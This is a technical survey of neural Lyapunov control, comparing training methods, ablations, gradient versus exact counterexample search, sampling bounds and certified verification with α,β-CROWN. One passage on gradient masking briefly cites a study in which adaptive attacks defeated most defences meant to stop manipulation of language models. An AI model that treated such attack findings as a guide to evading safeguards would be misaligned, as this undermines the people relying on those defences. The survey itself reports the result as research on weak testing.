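The baselines were LQR, sum-of-squares programming (which looks for polynomial Lyapunov functions), Chang and colleagues' method, and a 2022 variant of it by Zhou and colleagues for systems with unknown dynamics. On the pendulum with the same torque limit, Chang and colleagues' method took 519 seconds and produced an average region of 13. That average counts failed runs as zero, and only 20 per cent of the runs succeeded, so the successful ones must have averaged about 65, slightly more than the new method's 61. The new method's advantage on the pendulum was therefore speed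 and reliability more than the size of a typical successful region. For path tracking, the new method did produce larger regions than Chang and colleagues' method, whose regions never exceeded 2.8.

On the cartpole and PVTOL, no baseline produced a certificate, usually because dReal did not finish. For the cartpole's LQR controller, dReal found a counterexample in a box of half-width 0.16 but gave no answer for 0.15 within the two-hour limit. These results show how slow the solver was, but most of them do not establish whether the baseline controllers were stable on the boxes tested.

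The new method's regions on these two systems were tiny. The average cartpole region covers 0.13 per cent of its box and the PVTOL region less than 0.02 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for the average pendulum region. Wu and colleagues note that the excluded neighbourhood takes up only 0.01 per cent of the cartpole's box, but it is about 8 per cent of the size of the certified region, which is the fairer comparison.

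### What the search saves and what the solver decides

One ablation removes gradient search and takes every counterexample from the mixed-integer solver. Runs on the pendulum then took more than 300 seconds instead of 8.1, the average region shrank from 61 to 42, and 80 per cent of runs succeeded. Path tracking runs took more than 550 seconds, with an average region of 1.1 and a success rate of 10 per cent. The reported times imply a slowdown by a factor of roughly 40 to 60, less than the two orders of magnitude that Wu and colleagues claim for the pendulum and the several they claim for path tracking.

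The smaller averages again count failures as zeros. Path tracking succeeded in 10 per cent of runs and averaged 1.1 over all of them, so the region averaged about 11 when it did succeed, which is as good as the full method. For the pendulum the corresponding figure is about 52. The ablation is therefore strong evidence that gradient search makes training faster, and with a time limit of ten minutes or so, a faster method also succeeds more often. It gives little reason to think that networks learn anything from gradient counterexamples that they would not learn from exact ones.

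A second ablation keeps gradient search and replaces the mixed-integer solver with dReal. This made almost no difference on the pendulum, with a runtime of 6.0 seconds and an average region size of 57. For path tracking starting from LQR, the time rose to 421 seconds and the success rate fell to 60 per cent. No path-tracking run starting from reinforcement learning succeeded. The cartpole and PVTOL runs did not finish within their limits of 2 and 24 hours, respectively. Even with a good search, the final candidate still has to be verified, and on the larger systems verification determined whether there was a result.

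This division of labour is sensible because mistakes by the search do little harm. If it misses a violation, the solver can catch it at the next call, and only some training is wasted. Soundness depends on the solver's linear bounds for the dynamics, its limits for the neurons, the size of the shell, and the set of states that the designer gives it to check. The PVTOL error was in that set of states. Even if a solver proves everything it is given, the proof doesn't cover states that the code left out.

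Later methods have improved on all four results. On the same pendulum, with the same box and torque limit, Shi and colleagues report a region of area 53 for a released 2023 model, 239 for Yang and colleagues' method and 505 for their own. The box has area 576. For path tracking, the figures are 14, 18 and 21. Shi and colleagues also raise the cartpole region from 0.037 to 1.35. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion* (2025) reports 306 for the cartpole, more than the volume of the 2023 box, though it works in continuous time and expands the box during training. Verification is also faster. Yang and colleagues re-checked a 2023 cartpole model in 129 seconds, compared with 448 for the original verifier.

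Neither ablation tests training on gradient counterexamples alone, with the solver used only for the final proof. Yang and colleagues trained this way and obtained larger regions, so the solver's counterexamples were evidently not essential. But they also changed the verifier and stopped requiring V to decrease over the whole box, so the comparison does not show how much the solver's counterexamples contributed in 2023.

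## Lyapunov-stable neural control (2024): training on gradient counterexamples alone

Wu and colleagues used gradient search to speed up training but still called an exact solver at regular intervals. In the 2024 method from Yang and colleagues, gradient search supplies every counterexample, and the verifier α,β-CROWN runs only after training. Three of the team, Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and Russ Tedrake, had also worked on the 2021 mixed-integer method, where the solver was the bottleneck. The 2024 method also changes the stability condition, so it takes some work to separate the effects of the two changes.

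### A condition on the region instead of the box

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and mixed-integer solvers work on sets with explicit limits, such as a box. The region S has no explicit limits because its shape depends on V, which changes throughout training. Earlier methods therefore enforced the decrease condition at every state in the box B, then looked for a large sublevel set that did not reach the edge of B. Some of the effort in the first step goes to states outside the final region, for which the certificate guarantees nothing. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues adds that this approach is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

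Let F(x) = V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x), so that a positive F means that V falls too slowly. Yang and colleagues replace the two steps with the single condition described earlier, at every state x in B:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both F(x) ≤ 0 and g(x) in B

The verifier still covers the whole box, but any state with V at or above ρ passes automatically. The proof that S is forward invariant does not use the values of V on the edge of the box, so S can reach the edge.

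Yang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a single integrator, a system whose input directly sets its velocity. Its state x has two coordinates, and each step adds 0.1u to x. With the controller u = −x, each step multiplies the state by 0.9 and V = x₁² + x₂² by 0.81, which is below the 0.9 that κ = 0.1 allows. Let B be the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates. Every state in B satisfies the decrease condition and moves towards the centre, so the whole square is stable. The older method can certify only the largest disc that fits inside, with an area of 3.14. V is 2 at the corners, so under the new condition any ρ above 2 extends the region to the whole square, with an area of 4.

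The difference grows quickly with dimension. With six coordinates, the largest ball would fill only 8 per cent of the box, and with eight, 1.6 per cent. The example favours the newer method, though, because part of the loss comes from the round shape of V. If V were the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, its sublevel sets would be squares and the older method would lose almost nothing.

The new condition also allows a box that extends beyond the region of attraction. In the earlier one-dimensional system, next x = 0.5x + 0.5x³, with a box from −2 to 2, the state x = 1 never moves, so no function V can fall there and the whole-box condition cannot be met. The new condition holds with V = x² and ρ = 0.89, because it does not require V to fall at states beyond about ±0.943. A designer can therefore choose the box before knowing how large the stable region is.

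### The training loss

Training adjusts a controller and a V that meet some of the requirements by construction. The controller is

π(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(0) + u*)

where φ is a network, u* is the input that holds the system at the equilibrium, and the clamp keeps the result within the input limits. At x = 0 the two network terms cancel, so the equilibrium stays an equilibrium whatever the weights are. V is either a neural function of the kind described earlier or a quadratic function xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x, with a small fixed ε and a trainable matrix R. Both are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Yang and colleagues note that neural functions can take more shapes, but that quadratic ones are often easier to train.

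That leaves the decrease condition and the requirement that the next state stay in the box. Let H be the total distance by which the coordinates of the next state overshoot the box, so that H is 0 if the next state is inside. The violation loss is

L(x) = max(0, min(max(0, F(x)) + c₀H, ρ − V(x)))

where c₀ is a positive weight. The first entry in the minimum is 0 when V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box. The second is 0 or negative when x lies outside the region. Either is enough to make L zero, so L is zero throughout the box exactly when the new condition holds.

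Because L is the minimum of two entries, training can remove a counterexample either by making V decrease at that state or by moving the state out of the region. Suppose that ρ = 0.95 in the one-dimensional system. At x = 0.96 the first entry is 0.021 and the second is 0.028, so L is 0.021 and gradient descent reduces the violation of the decrease condition. At x = 0.97 the violation is worse, with a first entry of 0.039, but the second entry is only 0.009, so L is 0.009. If V were trainable, gradient descent would raise V at that state, pushing the state out of the region.

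Pushing states out is sometimes the right remedy, but this loss alone does nothing to stop the region from shrinking to almost nothing. As Shi and colleagues point out, a V that is large nearly everywhere meets the condition trivially. The volume of S has no formula that training could maximise directly, so Yang and colleagues pick candidate states xᵢ that they want inside the region and add

sum over i of max(0, V(xᵢ)/ρ − 1)

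This term is positive whenever a candidate lies outside the sublevel set. The candidates should surround the equilibrium so that the region grows in every direction, but irregularly scattered candidates could impose conflicting requirements on the shape of V. Yang and colleagues therefore start with states on a single level set of the LQR controller's quadratic Lyapunov function. Once training has produced a reasonable region, they can take new candidates from just outside it.

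Another term penalises the sum of the absolute values of all trainable parameters. This indirectly limits how steeply the networks can vary, which makes them easier to verify. It is the only term meant specifically to help the exact verification after training.

### Two gradient searches in each round

The training algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sample states on the edge of the box and move them along the edge by gradient descent on V. Set ρ to γ times the lowest value found, where γ is above 1.
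2. Sample states throughout the box and move them by gradient ascent on L, returning any that leave the box to its edge. Add the resulting states to the training set.
3. Update the networks by gradient descent on the combined loss, for several passes over the accumulated training set.

The first search may miss the lowest value of V on the edge and so set ρ too high. In the 2021 method, that error would have undermined the proof, so Dai and colleagues found the minimum with an exact solver. Here ρ is only a candidate that the verifier tests later. The method deliberately sets ρ above the lowest edge value, because a γ above 1 lets the region meet the edge of the box along a stretch instead of at a single point.

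In the second search, a trial state does not move if it starts where L is zero over a whole neighbourhood, because the gradient there is zero. The search therefore depends on some of its random starting states landing where L is already positive.

Yang and colleagues begin with a small box and enlarge it in stages. On their code page, they recommend starting at a tenth of the full scale and initializing training on each larger box with the model trained on the previous one. At the end of training, the program runs one more gradient search, which usually finds no counterexamples. If it does find some, they advise switching off the violation loss and lowering γ until the search finds none. This leaves a smaller candidate region, chosen using the same kind of search that guided training.

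The verifier then checks the condition exactly, and a bisection finds the largest ρ that it can prove. In the pendulum example on the code page, the verifier proves the region for the initial guess of ρ = 603.5, and the bisection raises ρ to about 708. As in earlier methods, the check leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, here a rectangle with a default size of 0.1 per cent. The invariance proof assumes that the condition holds at every state in S, so a complete proof of convergence needs a separate argument for that rectangle.

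### Output feedback

So far the controller has received the exact state. Real sensors often measure only part of it, or some function of it, such as a distance. In this setting, known as output feedback, the controller works from a measurement y = h(x) and an estimate x̂ of the state. Yang and colleagues train a second network φₒ, the observer, to update the estimate:

next x̂ = f(x̂, u) + φₒ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φₒ(x̂, 0)

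The first term is the model's prediction from the current estimate. The difference y − h(x̂) is the gap between the actual measurement and the one the estimate implies. If the gap is zero, the last two terms cancel and the observer makes no correction, so a perfect estimate stays perfect. The gap can also be zero when the estimate is wrong. For instance, a pendulum's estimated angle may be right while its estimated velocity is wrong, and the error then shows up in the angle one step later.

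The controller receives both the state estimate x̂ and the measurement y. The best controller for a linear system needs only the estimate, but in a nonlinear system several true states may share the same estimate, and the measurement can help tell them apart.

The closed loop now has to bring both the state x and the estimation error e = x̂ − x to zero. Yang and colleagues stack the two into one state (x, e). Its next value depends only on its present one, so the definitions of V, S and the decrease condition carry over unchanged. The certified region becomes a set of pairs (x, e), so it specifies which initial estimation errors are allowed for each starting state. The drawback is that (x, e) has twice as many dimensions as x.

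Training also needs a loss term for the observer's error in predicting the next state, in effect averaged over random states in the box. Yang and colleagues found that without this term, training could easily diverge and leave the observer unstable. Their guarantee covers uncertainty only in the initial state and the initial estimate, and it assumes an exact model and noise-free measurements.

"Lyapunov-stable neural control" certifies neural controllers for two systems with output feedback and describes them as the first of their kind. One system is a pendulum whose sensor measures only the angle and whose motor is limited to a third of the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum. Earlier work on the pendulum with full state information allowed more than eight times that gravitational torque. The other is a planar quadrotor that has to stay one metre above the ground using a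 lidar, which measures six distances with laser beams, cut off at five metres. The quadrotor has four state variables (height, tilt and their rates of change), so the stacked state has eight.

Simulations suggest that these controllers work far outside their certified regions. In one simulation, a quadrotor settles even though the initial estimate of its height is off by 0.5 metres. The proof does not cover this run, because the box used for verification allows an error of at most 0.05 metres.

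### The reformulation or the cheap counterexamples?

The planar quadrotor with full state information gives the most direct evidence. Yang and colleagues used a box that allows tilts of up to 90 degrees and velocities of up to 4 metres per second, and trained with gradient counterexamples under each condition. Under the whole-box condition, the search always found violations, so no candidate was worth sending to the verifier. Under the new condition, training produced a controller and a V that passed the exact check. The contrast was the same in the lidar version, where the search soon found no more violations under the new condition.

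Both cases used the same search, so the small amount of compute needed to find counterexamples cannot explain the difference. The whole-box condition works, roughly, only if the whole box lies inside the region of attraction, and a box this large in six dimensions probably does not. If no controller and V could remove every counterexample, finding more of them would not have helped.

But the comparison does not show that the older condition fails in general. Yang and colleagues describe the outcome without giving counts of runs or violations. A smaller box might also have made the older condition feasible. Dai and colleagues certified a planar quadrotor under that condition in 2021, although they used a learned approximation of the dynamics.

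In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues took pendulum and path-tracking networks trained with Wu and colleagues' code and verified them under the new condition without retraining them. Plots show that the certified regions grew, and retraining enlarged them further. The comparison with Chang and colleagues is harder to interpret, because that method's pendulum region had to fit inside a disc of radius 6 (area 113), while the new method used a box of area 576. The new method's larger region is therefore partly due to its larger domain.

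None of these comparisons includes training under the new condition with exact counterexamples, which would isolate the contribution of gradient search. Wu and colleagues' ablation suggests that the main benefit of gradient search is speed. Most plausibly, the reformulation made large boxes usable, and gradient search made training on them fast. Later work still uses exact solvers. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) verifies its conditions with mixed-integer programs and enlarges the certified region iteratively.

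### Do cheap counterexamples suffice?

Yang and colleagues conclude that counterexamples found by gradient search are enough to guide training, and that the verifier, which takes more compute, needs to run only once, after training. The table lists the five main systems on which they base this conclusion. The training times come from Shi and colleagues, who ran the released code.

| System | Dimensions | V | Controller layers | Observer layers | Training time |
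|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | neural | 8, 8, 8, 8 | none | 8.4 min |
| Path tracking | 2 | neural | 8, 8, 8, 8 | none | 12.4 min |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | quadratic | 8, 8 | none | 8.1 min |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | quadratic | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 7.3 min |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | quadratic | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 7.5 min |

All five passed the exact check. This is evidence that the gradient search did not systematically miss important violations, because the verifier would have rejected the resulting candidates. Training time also hardly depends on the number of dimensions, unlike in the solver-based methods. However, much of the computation now happens in the final check, which took 8.9 hours for the lidar quadrotor. The verifier also runs more than once, since the bisection calls it again for every value of ρ it tries.

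The results on the five systems show that the method can work, but not how often, because the paper presents models that passed without counting those that failed. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reran the method with five seeds per system in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* and found success rates ranging from 60 to 100 per cent.

Training relied on both counterexamples, which show where a candidate fails, and candidate states, which determine where the region should grow. The first candidate states came from LQR. Shi and colleagues regard this as a burden on the user, who has to solve a classical control problem before training the neural controller. For output feedback, the reference function also includes the estimation error, weighted by the inverse of its expected variance near the target, so the user must solve a second equation.

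Li and colleagues argue that counterexample training can only refine a controller and V that already nearly work, because from a poor starting point new counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. In their framework, training on counterexamples alone produced no successful controller for either the cartpole or the planar quadrotor, even when the only test was whether simulated trajectories converged. Their framework uses continuous time and a different loss, so this result does not directly test Yang and colleagues' method. But it makes it less likely that gradient counterexamples would have sufficed without the LQR-based candidates and the gradual enlargement of the box.

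In the largest problems, the two quadrotors, V was quadratic rather than a neural network, and the controller was small, with two layers of eight neurons. The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, so there are far fewer places where a search could miss a violation than with a neural V of the same dimension. The results therefore do not show that gradient search can find the important violations of a large neural V in eight dimensions.

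The certified regions are also small. Shi and colleagues measured a volume of 3.29 for the quadrotor with full state information, about 0.12 per cent of the box that Yang and colleagues list. For the lidar version, the share is about 0.0007 per cent. These percentages exaggerate the problem, because in high dimensions a modest reduction in width greatly reduces volume. An ellipsoid that reached 38 per cent of the way to every face of the eight-dimensional box would have roughly the same volume as the lidar region. Still, the guarantee leaves out most of the states in the designer's box.

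Yang and colleagues acknowledge that eight dimensions is moderate and that higher dimensions still make rigorous certification difficult. The verifier is one reason, but the search for counterexamples can also have trouble. Li and colleagues trained a controller for a three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables on gradient counterexamples for a long time, starting from one that already worked in simulation. After this training, longer searches with more restarts often still found violations.

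## What a failed search shows: a worked one-dimensional case

If a longer search finds violations that a shorter one missed, an empty result depends on the search as well as on the certificate. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the earlier one-dimensional system,

next x = 0.5x + 0.5x³

with V(x) = x², κ = 0.1 and a box from −1 to 1. The violation F(x) = V(next x) − 0.9V(x) multiplies out to

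F(x) = −0.65x² + 0.5x⁴ + 0.25x⁶

F is positive, so the decrease condition fails, wherever |x| exceeds about 0.947.

### Where the search ends up

Suppose ρ = 1, so that the candidate region contains every state with |x| < 1. The violating states, between 0.947 and 1 on each side, make up 5.3 per cent of the box. A gradient search starts from a random state and takes small steps in the direction that increases F. The slope of F is

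F′(x) = x(−1.3 + 2x² + 1.5x⁴)

For positive x, this is negative below x ≈ 0.692, where x² = (−2 + √11.8)/3 ≈ 0.478, and positive above it. Negative x mirrors this. A search that starts beyond 0.692 therefore moves outwards and passes through the violating states on its way to the edge of the box. It has to record the states it visits, because it stops at x = 1, where V = ρ, just outside the region. A search that starts closer in moves to x = 0, where F is 0, and stays there.

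The starts beyond 0.692 make up 30.8 per cent of the box. The probability that N independent starts all miss is 0.692ᴺ, or 2.5 per cent for ten starts.

In their tutorial, Li and colleagues warn that gradient descent is fast but typically finds only a local optimum. Whenever the decrease condition holds near the equilibrium, F has a local maximum there, because it is 0 at the equilibrium and negative all around it. Searches that start nearby converge to this maximum.

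Dividing F by V removes the trap. The ratio, (1 + x²)²/4 − 0.9, has the same sign as F away from zero but increases with |x| from the centre to the edge, so every start except x = 0 leads to the violation. With the same certificate, 69 per cent of starts fail when the search maximises F, and practically none fail when it maximises the ratio. This works so well because the system is simple. In general, the ratio can have local maxima of its own.

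### Clipped losses

Training losses usually ignore states where the conditions hold, since there is nothing to repair there. Here that means replacing F with max(0, F). The clipped loss is flat at those states, so a gradient search that starts at one never moves. This happens for 94.7 per cent of starts, so the probability that ten starts all miss is 0.947¹⁰, or about 58 per cent. Reducing that probability below 1 per cent takes 86 starts, compared with 13 when the search uses F itself.

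The same holds in any number of dimensions. A search on a fully clipped loss moves only if it starts at a counterexample, so its gradient steps do not help it detect violations, and it finds them only as often as random sampling does. The steps are still useful for training because they turn mild violations into worse ones.

When ρ is lower, the search also has to stay inside the candidate region, and clipping can be applied in more than one place. With ρ = 0.9, the violating states form a band about 0.0014 wide on each side, from 0.9473 to 0.9487. The table compares three objectives, assuming very small steps.

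| Objective to maximise | Starts that succeed | Ten starts all miss | Starts for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(F, ρ − V) | 30.8% | 2.5% | 13 |
| min(max(0, F), ρ − V) | 5.3% | 58% | 86 |
| max(0, min(max(0, F), ρ − V)) | 0.14% | 98.6% | 3,314 |

With the first objective, states outside the region move in and states beyond 0.692 move out, and both end up in the band, however thin it is. The second objective gives no search direction inside the region but still moves states that start outside it inward. The third gives no direction except in the band, so gradient search from a thousand starts does no better than a thousand random draws from the box and misses the band about 25 per cent of the time.

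The third objective is the violation loss that Yang and colleagues' published algorithm searches on, without the term for leaving the box, which is zero here. Their released program may use a different version, since its instructions do not give the objective. Li and colleagues' two-stage method searches on an unclipped objective, the smallest of V̇, V − c′ and c − V, where c′ and c are the inner and outer thresholds. This corresponds to the first row of the table, with an extra term that keeps the search away from the equilibrium.

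Thin bands like this one occur in practice. Li and colleagues report that small counterexamples can remain near both thresholds even after counterexample training. Finding them also requires small steps. Suppose a search on the first objective uses only the sign of the gradient, so that every step is exactly 0.01. Once the search reaches the band, it jumps back and forth across it and lands inside only about one time in seven. The chance that all ten starts miss then rises from 2.5 per cent to about 65 per cent. Shrinking the step during the search avoids this.

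Spreading out the starts can also help. If the designer divides the box into ten equal intervals and starts once in each, the search on F with ρ = 1 always finds the violation, because it climbs there from every start between 0.8 and 1. With the clipped loss, spreading the starts this way only lowers the probability of a miss from 58 to 54 per cent. Li and colleagues note a similar benefit for certified training in their tutorial, where splitting the domain into smaller pieces makes the search for counterexamples more efficient. In six dimensions, however, dividing each axis into ten intervals produces a million pieces to search.

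### Restarts in higher dimensions

The number of random starts needed in higher dimensions depends on the shape of the set of successful starts. Suppose a start succeeds only if every coordinate lies in an interval like the one above, as might happen when the violation sits in the corners of the box. The share of successful starts is then 0.308ⁿ in n dimensions. The average number of starts before the first success is the inverse of that share:

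- 1/0.308⁶ ≈ 1,160 in six dimensions
- 1/0.308¹² ≈ 1.35 million in twelve

With the clipped loss, the share per coordinate is 0.053, so the averages are about 47 million and 2 × 10¹⁵.

Extra dimensions can also make the search easier. Suppose the system consists of six independent copies of the original, V is the sum of the six squares, and the decrease condition must hold throughout the box. F is then the sum of six one-dimensional terms, and the search moves each coordinate separately. It finds a violation if at least one coordinate starts beyond 0.692, because that coordinate moves to the edge and adds 0.1 to F while the others add 0 or more. The probability of success from one start is 1 − 0.692⁶, or 89 per cent. The product rule therefore describes an unfavourable case, and a designer who does not know where the violations are cannot tell which case applies.

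A small candidate region is a problem in either case. Li and colleagues note that the region of attraction takes up a vanishing share of the domain as the number of dimensions grows. Even for their cartpole, which has four state variables, it ended up below 1 per cent, so nearly all random states fall outside it. For the quadrotor with a lidar, the certified region fills about 0.0007 per cent of its box. If the final candidate was about that size and the program searched on the printed, fully clipped loss, only about one start in 140,000 fell inside the region. If violations had filled 1 per cent of the region, only about one start in 14 million would have hit them. An empty search would then have been almost no evidence that the region was free of violations, and confidence in the controller would rest on the verifier, which did prove the region.

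### Training against one particular search

So far V has stayed fixed while the search varied. During training, V also changes in response to the search, which can make the search less effective.

Researchers who study image classifiers encountered this problem early. Adversarial training, which has the same structure as the counterexample-guided loop, uses gradient search to find small changes to an image that cause a mistake, then trains the classifier on the altered images. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018) that training against single-step gradient attacks can produce a loss that curves sharply around the training images. The single step then points in a poor direction and the attack fails, but the classifier remains vulnerable to other attacks, including ones computed on a different network. This is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated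 Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences and found that seven worked by making gradients useless to an attacker. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

Weak searches still make defences look better than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. For most of them, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. This result concerns weak testing in general, and gradient masking is one cause of weak testing.

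A similar selection effect could arise with Lyapunov functions. Each round of training repairs the violations that the search found. A later round can repair any violation in the new V that the search can reach, but a violation survives if the slopes around it lead the search away. Training stops when the search finds nothing, so the remaining violations are the ones that this search is worst at finding.

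There is little direct evidence of how often masking happens in control. The five main systems that Yang and colleagues trained on gradient counterexamples all passed an exact check, so it is not inevitable. Longer searches still find violations on the quadrotor with twelve state variables, but that may simply be a hard problem. It is still sensible to test the final candidate with a search that training did not use, such as one with a different objective, smaller steps or no gradients. A sound verifier avoids the problem because its bounds cover every state in a block, regardless of the gradients.

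### From a grid to a proof

The grid method from the first section can prove the decrease condition here. It needs a Lipschitz constant L for F:

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y in the region

With ρ = 0.81, the region is |x| < 0.9. We set aside the states within 0.1 of zero for the moment, which leaves two intervals. On these, F is steepest at 0.9, where the slope is about 1.174, so we can use L = 1.174. We divide the intervals into cells 0.01 wide and evaluate F at the 160 midpoints. Every state is within 0.005 of a midpoint, so F can exceed its value at that midpoint by at most 1.174 × 0.005, or about 0.0059. The highest value at any midpoint is −0.0071, at |x| = 0.105, so F is negative throughout both intervals.

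The margin vanishes near zero, but for this system the decrease condition can be proved there with algebra. F equals x² times (−0.65 + 0.5x² + 0.25x⁴), and the bracket is below −0.64 whenever |x| is at most 0.1, so F is negative in that range except at x = 0. Together the two arguments prove the decrease condition for the whole region.

If F is at most −m everywhere on the part that the grid covers, a spacing of 2m/L is always fine enough. The margin m shrinks as the region approaches its limit, so the grid has to become finer. At ρ = 0.897, just below the largest valid threshold of about 0.8974, the margin at the outer edge is only about 0.0003, and the rule gives a spacing of 0.00039 and about 4,400 points.

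In n dimensions, the corner of a cell is √n times as far from its centre as the middle of a face is. A box of width w along each axis then needs about

(wL√n / 2m)ⁿ

points. With w = 2, L = 1.174 and m = 0.00645, the smallest margin in the first example, this comes to about 8 × 10¹⁵ points in six dimensions and 4 × 10³³ in twelve. In the unfavourable case above, gradient search needed about 1,160 starts in six dimensions to find a violation. Proving that there is none by covering the box takes trillions of times as many evaluations.

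L must itself be a proven bound, since the region may contain steeper slopes than the sample does. The usual method is to multiply bounds for the separate parts, which tends to overestimate the maximum slope. On the full box, V and the map to the next state each have a slope of at most 2, so V(next x) has a slope of at most 4, and 0.9V adds at most 1.8. This gives L = 5.8, but the true maximum slope of F is 2.2. The looser constant requires 2.6 times as many points in one dimension and about 340 times as many in six.

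In *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018) derive a similar Lipschitz bound for V̇ in continuous time. The bound is the largest gradient of V times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, plus the Lipschitz constant of V's gradient times the highest speed. In their two-dimensional example it is about 186, almost all of it from one tiny disc where the dynamics change abruptly. A uniform grid would need the spacing required by that disc across the whole region.

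### What random samples establish

Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee for much less computation. Suppose someone draws N states independently and uniformly from the candidate region, after training has finished, and finds no violation among them. If violations filled a share p of the region, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that probability to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the share with 95 per cent confidence:

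p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For N = 1,000, the bound on the violating set's share of the region is 0.30 per cent. In the example with ρ = 0.9, the violating band fills about 0.15 per cent of the region. If a thousand samples contained no violations, the bound would therefore be correct, even though the certificate is invalid.

Liu and colleagues suggest using the Chernoff bound for this purpose. A common version, which also allows for samples that fail, requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples to bound the violating share to within ε of the observed share with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.3 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, that is about 166,000 samples. When every sample passes, the bound for clean samples requires far fewer.

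Neither formula contains the number of dimensions, which makes sampling attractive for large systems. However, a region that takes up little of the volume can still be wide. A cube that fills 0.3 per cent of a box is 38 per cent as wide as the box in six dimensions and 62 per cent as wide in twelve. The guarantee also concerns a starting state drawn at random, so it is of little use if the system tends to start in, or pass through, the violating part.

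The same calculation applies to gradient search if its starts are independent, but it then bounds the share of starts from which the search would succeed. Ten failures show with 95 per cent confidence that this share is below 26 per cent. With a good objective, the search may reach a violation from a large set of starts around it, so a failed search is more informative than the same number of random samples. However, the designer does not know how large that set is.

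The confidence level also assumes a single test, planned in advance. A training loop tests repeatedly and stops when a search finds no counterexample. With ρ = 0.9 and the fully clipped loss, a round of a thousand starts finds none about a quarter of the time. If V stayed the same, the probability of at least one such round in ten would be 94 per cent, so a loop that stops at the first one would probably accept the invalid certificate.

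Requiring several consecutive rounds without a counterexample makes this much less likely. For an oscillator with two state variables, Li and colleagues give example settings of 60,000 starting states, 300 gradient steps and 100 consecutive rounds without a counterexample. A single round of that size would almost certainly find the thin band in the one-dimensional example, even if the search were fully clipped. The statistical bound still requires new samples drawn after training, because the training loop has already adjusted V in response to the earlier ones.

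### When a small violating set is harmless

The violating states in the one-dimensional example still converge to 0 if |x| is below 1, so missing them does no harm. But even a small violating set may contain a second equilibrium, and a system that starts at that equilibrium stays there, which would invalidate the claimed stability region.

Liu and colleagues give conditions under which a small violating set cannot prevent convergence in continuous time. They consider the band of states with V between c₁ and c₂, and ask V to shrink at a rate a, so that V̇ < −aV. This may fail on part of the band, and V may even rise there, subject to four conditions:

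- The dynamics and the gradient of V are Lipschitz.
- The speed of the system is never zero in the band, which rules out a second equilibrium.
- The largest value of V̇ in the band is below ac₁.
- Each connected piece of the violating set has a volume below a threshold that depends on the other constants.

Every trajectory that starts slightly inside the outer level c₂ then reaches a level slightly above c₁ and stays at or below it.

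The proof uses the volume of the violating set to limit how long the state can stay in it. If V is rising at some state, V̇ cannot drop to −aV right next to it, so a small ball around that state lies in the violating set. As the state moves, a disc across its path sweeps out a tube that also lies in the set. The tube's volume is its cross-section times its length, so a small set can hold only a short tube. Because the speed has a positive minimum, the state soon leaves the set. V̇ also takes time to climb from clearly negative values to positive ones and to come back down. If the whole crossing is short enough, V falls more at the two ends than it rises in the middle.

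Their example is a two-dimensional system that spirals towards the origin, with V = x₁² + x₂². In a disc of radius 0.01 around the point (0.8, 0), they weaken the inward pull and reverse it at the centre, where V̇ reaches 0.0128. The band runs from radius 0.7 to 1, and a = 2. The third condition holds easily, since ac₁ is 0.98. The disc's area, 3.14 × 10⁻⁴, is below the threshold of 3.86 × 10⁻⁴. The paper prints the threshold as 3.95 × 10⁻⁴, the larger of two candidate values, although its definition requires the smaller, but the disc's area is below both. The theorem shows that trajectories from just inside radius 1 converge to a disc of radius about 0.704. The threshold applies to each piece separately, so the conclusion also holds with several such discs at the same distance from the origin.

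This kind of result can be combined with sampling. The threshold is 0.024 per cent of the band's area, so about 12,400 samples without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence that the violating set is small enough. If the other three conditions also hold, convergence follows with the same confidence, even though the samples do not rule out violations.

The combination scales badly with dimension, however. The threshold is proportional to the cross-section of the tube, whose radius in the example is 0.0021. With the same constants in six dimensions, the threshold would fall to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the number of samples would rise to about 7 × 10¹⁴. Liu and colleagues call the threshold rather conservative, because the tube is about a fifth as wide as the disc it passes through. The Lipschitz constants, the lowest speed and the largest V̇ must also be valid throughout the band, which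 random samples cannot guarantee. Nor does the argument carry over directly to discrete time, because the state jumps instead of sweeping out a tube and can land in one violating piece after another.

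## The exact check after training: how α,β-CROWN proves a region

A sound verifier computes bounds that hold at every state in a block, including the states that sampling and gradient search leave out. α,β-CROWN, which proved the regions of Yang and colleagues, works this way. It took first place in the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

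### Bounding a block of states

The simplest certified bounds come from interval arithmetic, which takes the worst value of each term separately. In the one-dimensional example with κ = 0.1, the decrease condition holds wherever

F(x) = −0.65x² + 0.5x⁴ + 0.25x⁶

is at most 0. On the block from 0.5 to 0.9, the first term is highest at 0.5 and the other two are highest at 0.9. F therefore cannot exceed

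−0.65(0.5)² + 0.5(0.9)⁴ + 0.25(0.9)⁶ ≈ +0.30

This bound is inconclusive, although F never rises above −0.066 on the block. It is loose because it uses x = 0.5 in one term and x = 0.9 in the others, and no state has both values.

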